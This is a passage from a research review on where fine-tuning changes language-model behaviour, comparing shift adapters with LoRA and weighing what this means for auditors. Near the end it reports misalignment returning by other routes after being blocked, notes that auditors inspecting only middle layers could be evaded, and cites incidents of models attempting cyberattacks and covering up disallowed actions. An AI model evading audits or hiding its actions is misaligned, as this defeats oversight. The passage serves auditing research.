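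This agrees with the mismatch Zhao and colleagues found between the layers that change most and those that learn best when trained alone, and it is a good reason not to locate behaviour by the size of changes. It is weaker evidence of where fine-tuning put the behaviour, because the scores cover everything the fine-tuned model uses for the task, including mechanisms the base model already had. MLPs made up a larger share of the important components than of all components, but each MLP block counts as one component and is much larger than an attention head.

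Li and colleagues also used the locations to guide fine-tuning. They froze the components that two tasks shared, fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task, and tested it on the other. In all nine comparisons, the model did 2 to 84 percent better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning. They don't report how well it learned the first task, or how freezing random components would compare. Freezing may have helped partly by making the fine-tuning weaker.

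### A constant shift in place of an adapter

Searching adapted MLPs for new features makes most sense if fine-tuning adds new computation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that it mostly switches on abilities the base model already has. They trained rank-8 adapters on every linear projection of 18 models and split what each adapter adds into two parts. If z is the input to an adapted matrix and μ is its average over many prompts, then

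ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW (z − μ)

The first part is a constant vector, and only the second varies with the input. Gröger and colleagues kept one part at a time, and the table gives the share of the adapter's gain that remained.

| What the adapter learned | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Four styles, such as answering in French | 88% | 33% |
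| Three simple rules, such as repeating the last word | 92% | 57% |
| An arbitrary letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| An arbitrary 26-entry lookup table | 64% | 19% |

They then trained a "shift adapter," which adds one learned vector to the residual stream after each layer, the same for every token of every prompt. On the 17 tasks, it averaged 74.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA and 62.0 percent for the base models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million.

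Checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B support the idea that a shift depends on an ability the model already has. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could teach the model to produce at least 40 of 42 writing systems, but a shift adapter could teach it only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

The evidence for this idea has several limits. The two parts overlap on the 17 tasks, since removing the constant part still left 61 percent of the gain, and two gentler removal methods left 75 and 84 percent. Most of these tasks need only a short answer or a choice between options, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. Gröger and colleagues also cite how similarly an adapter moves different inputs, but most of that similarity comes from the inputs and not from training. The average cosine to the shared direction on the tasks was 0.91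 for trained adapters and 0.84 for adapters with random weights. A constant vector can also sometimes store new information, so its success doesn't by itself prove that an ability was already there. Shift adapters learned much of the arbitrary lookup table, which no base model could have known.

The result is mixed evidence for the gate and up hypothesis. A constant added to the gate outputs can open closed neurons, so gate updates could still matter by making existing neurons easier to activate. The shift adapter is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because it matches LoRA without changing any MLP weights. The frozen gate and up projections turn its shift into different behaviour on different inputs, so a researcher could find middle-layer neurons that carry the new behaviour even though their weights never changed.

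The split also did not differ much between types of matrix. On the 17 tasks, the constant part accounted for a median of 97 to 98 percent of the squared size of what the adapter added, in both attention and the MLPs. The part that varies with the input was largest in the last tenth of the layers. If new computation has to depend on the input, these adapters had the most of it in those layers, not in the middle.

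A shift adapter would be a useful baseline. Researchers could train one first, then look for new neurons or features only in behaviour the shift does not reproduce.

### What auditors could do with a reliable location

An auditor examining a fine-tuned model usually has the weights from before and after fine-tuning and a list of behaviours to worry about. Knowing reliably where fine-tuning changes behaviour would narrow the search, suggest which weights to restore to test a suspicion, and show which activations to record. Even if the hypothesis about gate and up projections is right, it is currently too broad to narrow the search much. In Qwen2-7B, those projections in the central 14 layers contain 1.9 billion weights and about 265,000 neurons.

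In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that laws such as the EU AI Act will require this kind of evidence when a developer substantially modifies a high-risk system. They propose ten standards for explaining a change in behaviour. These include locating the change in specific components, intervening on those components to confirm the location, and comparing the model with a placebo, which is a model given the same kind of fine-tuning on harmless data.

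In one experiment, training the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B on bad medical advice made it less likely to recommend urgent care in emergencies. A placebo model trained on good advice showed no significant change. The two models' activations differed most in the third-to-last layer. Copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at that layer raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, while copying them at the third layer had no significant effect.

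An auditor can use this result to decide where to monitor or steer the model, but it doesn't show that the bad advice is in layer 22. Activations at that layer carry the effects of every earlier weight change, and the only other layer in the comparison came before most of those changes. In a larger Qwen model trained on the same kind of data, single-layer adapters stopped being effective well before the last few layers. Finding the weights responsible would require testing the model with parts of the update removed, or with only those parts kept.

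Location is also more useful for deciding where to look first than for ruling out a problem. Adapters can learn the same task in many parts of a model, and when Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked the features behind emergent misalignment, the misalignment returned by other routes with longer training. If auditors inspected only middle-layer MLPs, a developer with something to hide could train other matrices.

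Large interpretability teams are now putting less effort into complete accounts of how models work. Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of breaking models down into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

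One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to investigate why models misbehave, after incidents that included cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Knowing which part of an update caused a behaviour would help these investigations even if nobody knew what each neuron in that part computes.
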